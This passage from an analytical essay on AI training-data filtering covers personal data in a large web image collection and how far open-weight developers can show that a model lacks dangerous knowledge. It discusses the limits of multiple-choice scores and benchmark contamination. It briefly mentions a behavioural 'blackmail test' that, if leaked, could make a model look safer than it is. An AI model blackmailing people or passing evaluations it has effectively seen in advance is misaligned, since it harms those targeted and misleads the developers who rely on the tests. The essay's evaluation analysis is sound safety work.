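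Personal data is harder to find because no database of known examples exists, and building one would itself be a privacy problem. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion images with text from the web, and found personal information in it. The paper also argues that privacy laws in US states and other countries could apply to developers who train on the collection and companies that deploy the resulting models.

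To keep out personal details, a developer needs something like claim 4, because a home address identifies someone whether it appears in a caption, a scanned form or the background of a photograph. The people concerned can do little to help, because they would first have to discover that their details are among 12.8 billion samples, and few would think to look.

### Dangerous knowledge in open-weight models

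If a company hosts its own model and learns that a filter missed something, it can block certain questions, retrain the model or withdraw it. Once it has published the model's parameters, it can't do any of this to the copies people have downloaded. So a company that relies on exclusion to make the release safe needs to establish claim 5, that the model has not learned the content, before the release.

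No developer has shown this for a large general-purpose model, and developers usually argue for something weaker. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it argued that the release would add little to the danger, whatever the model had learned, rather than basing its case on its data filter. It had trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. This copy still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 and only slightly better, if at all, than open models already available.

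That argument is sensible for a single release, and it relies on testing the model the way an attacker would use it. It weakens when every developer uses it, because each new model raises the baseline for the next comparison. A series of small increases could make open models dangerous even if no single release adds much.

Testing the finished model can reveal knowledge that the data filters missed, but a low score leaves a lot of room for doubt. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers to a test with four options per question and guesses the rest. Its expected score is

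k + (1 − k) / 4

If a model scores exactly 25% on 1,000 four-option questions, the score expected from guessing, it could still know about 3% of the answers. That would hardly matter for a school subject, but with dangerous material the 3% could include the step an attacker needs. The result also applies only to the material tested. If the developer used the same test to define what its filter should remove, the model may do badly on those questions and much better on closely related ones. A separate test, written by people who haven't seen the filter's definition, would be more convincing.

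Contamination of an ordinary benchmark makes a model look better than it is. If test questions about dangerous biology leak into the training data, the model will instead look more dangerous than it is, and the developer will err on the side of caution. A leaked test of behaviour, like the blackmail test, can make a model look safer than it is, so developers have more reason to keep such tests private.

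Further training and search tools can undo some of a filter's effect, so the developer should also train copies of the model on the excluded subject, report how much text and computing power restoring the knowledge took, and test the model with relevant documents in the prompt. The results would at least indicate how much the model could help an attacker who had found the virologist's notes, which matters more to a decision about release than whether his blog was in the data.
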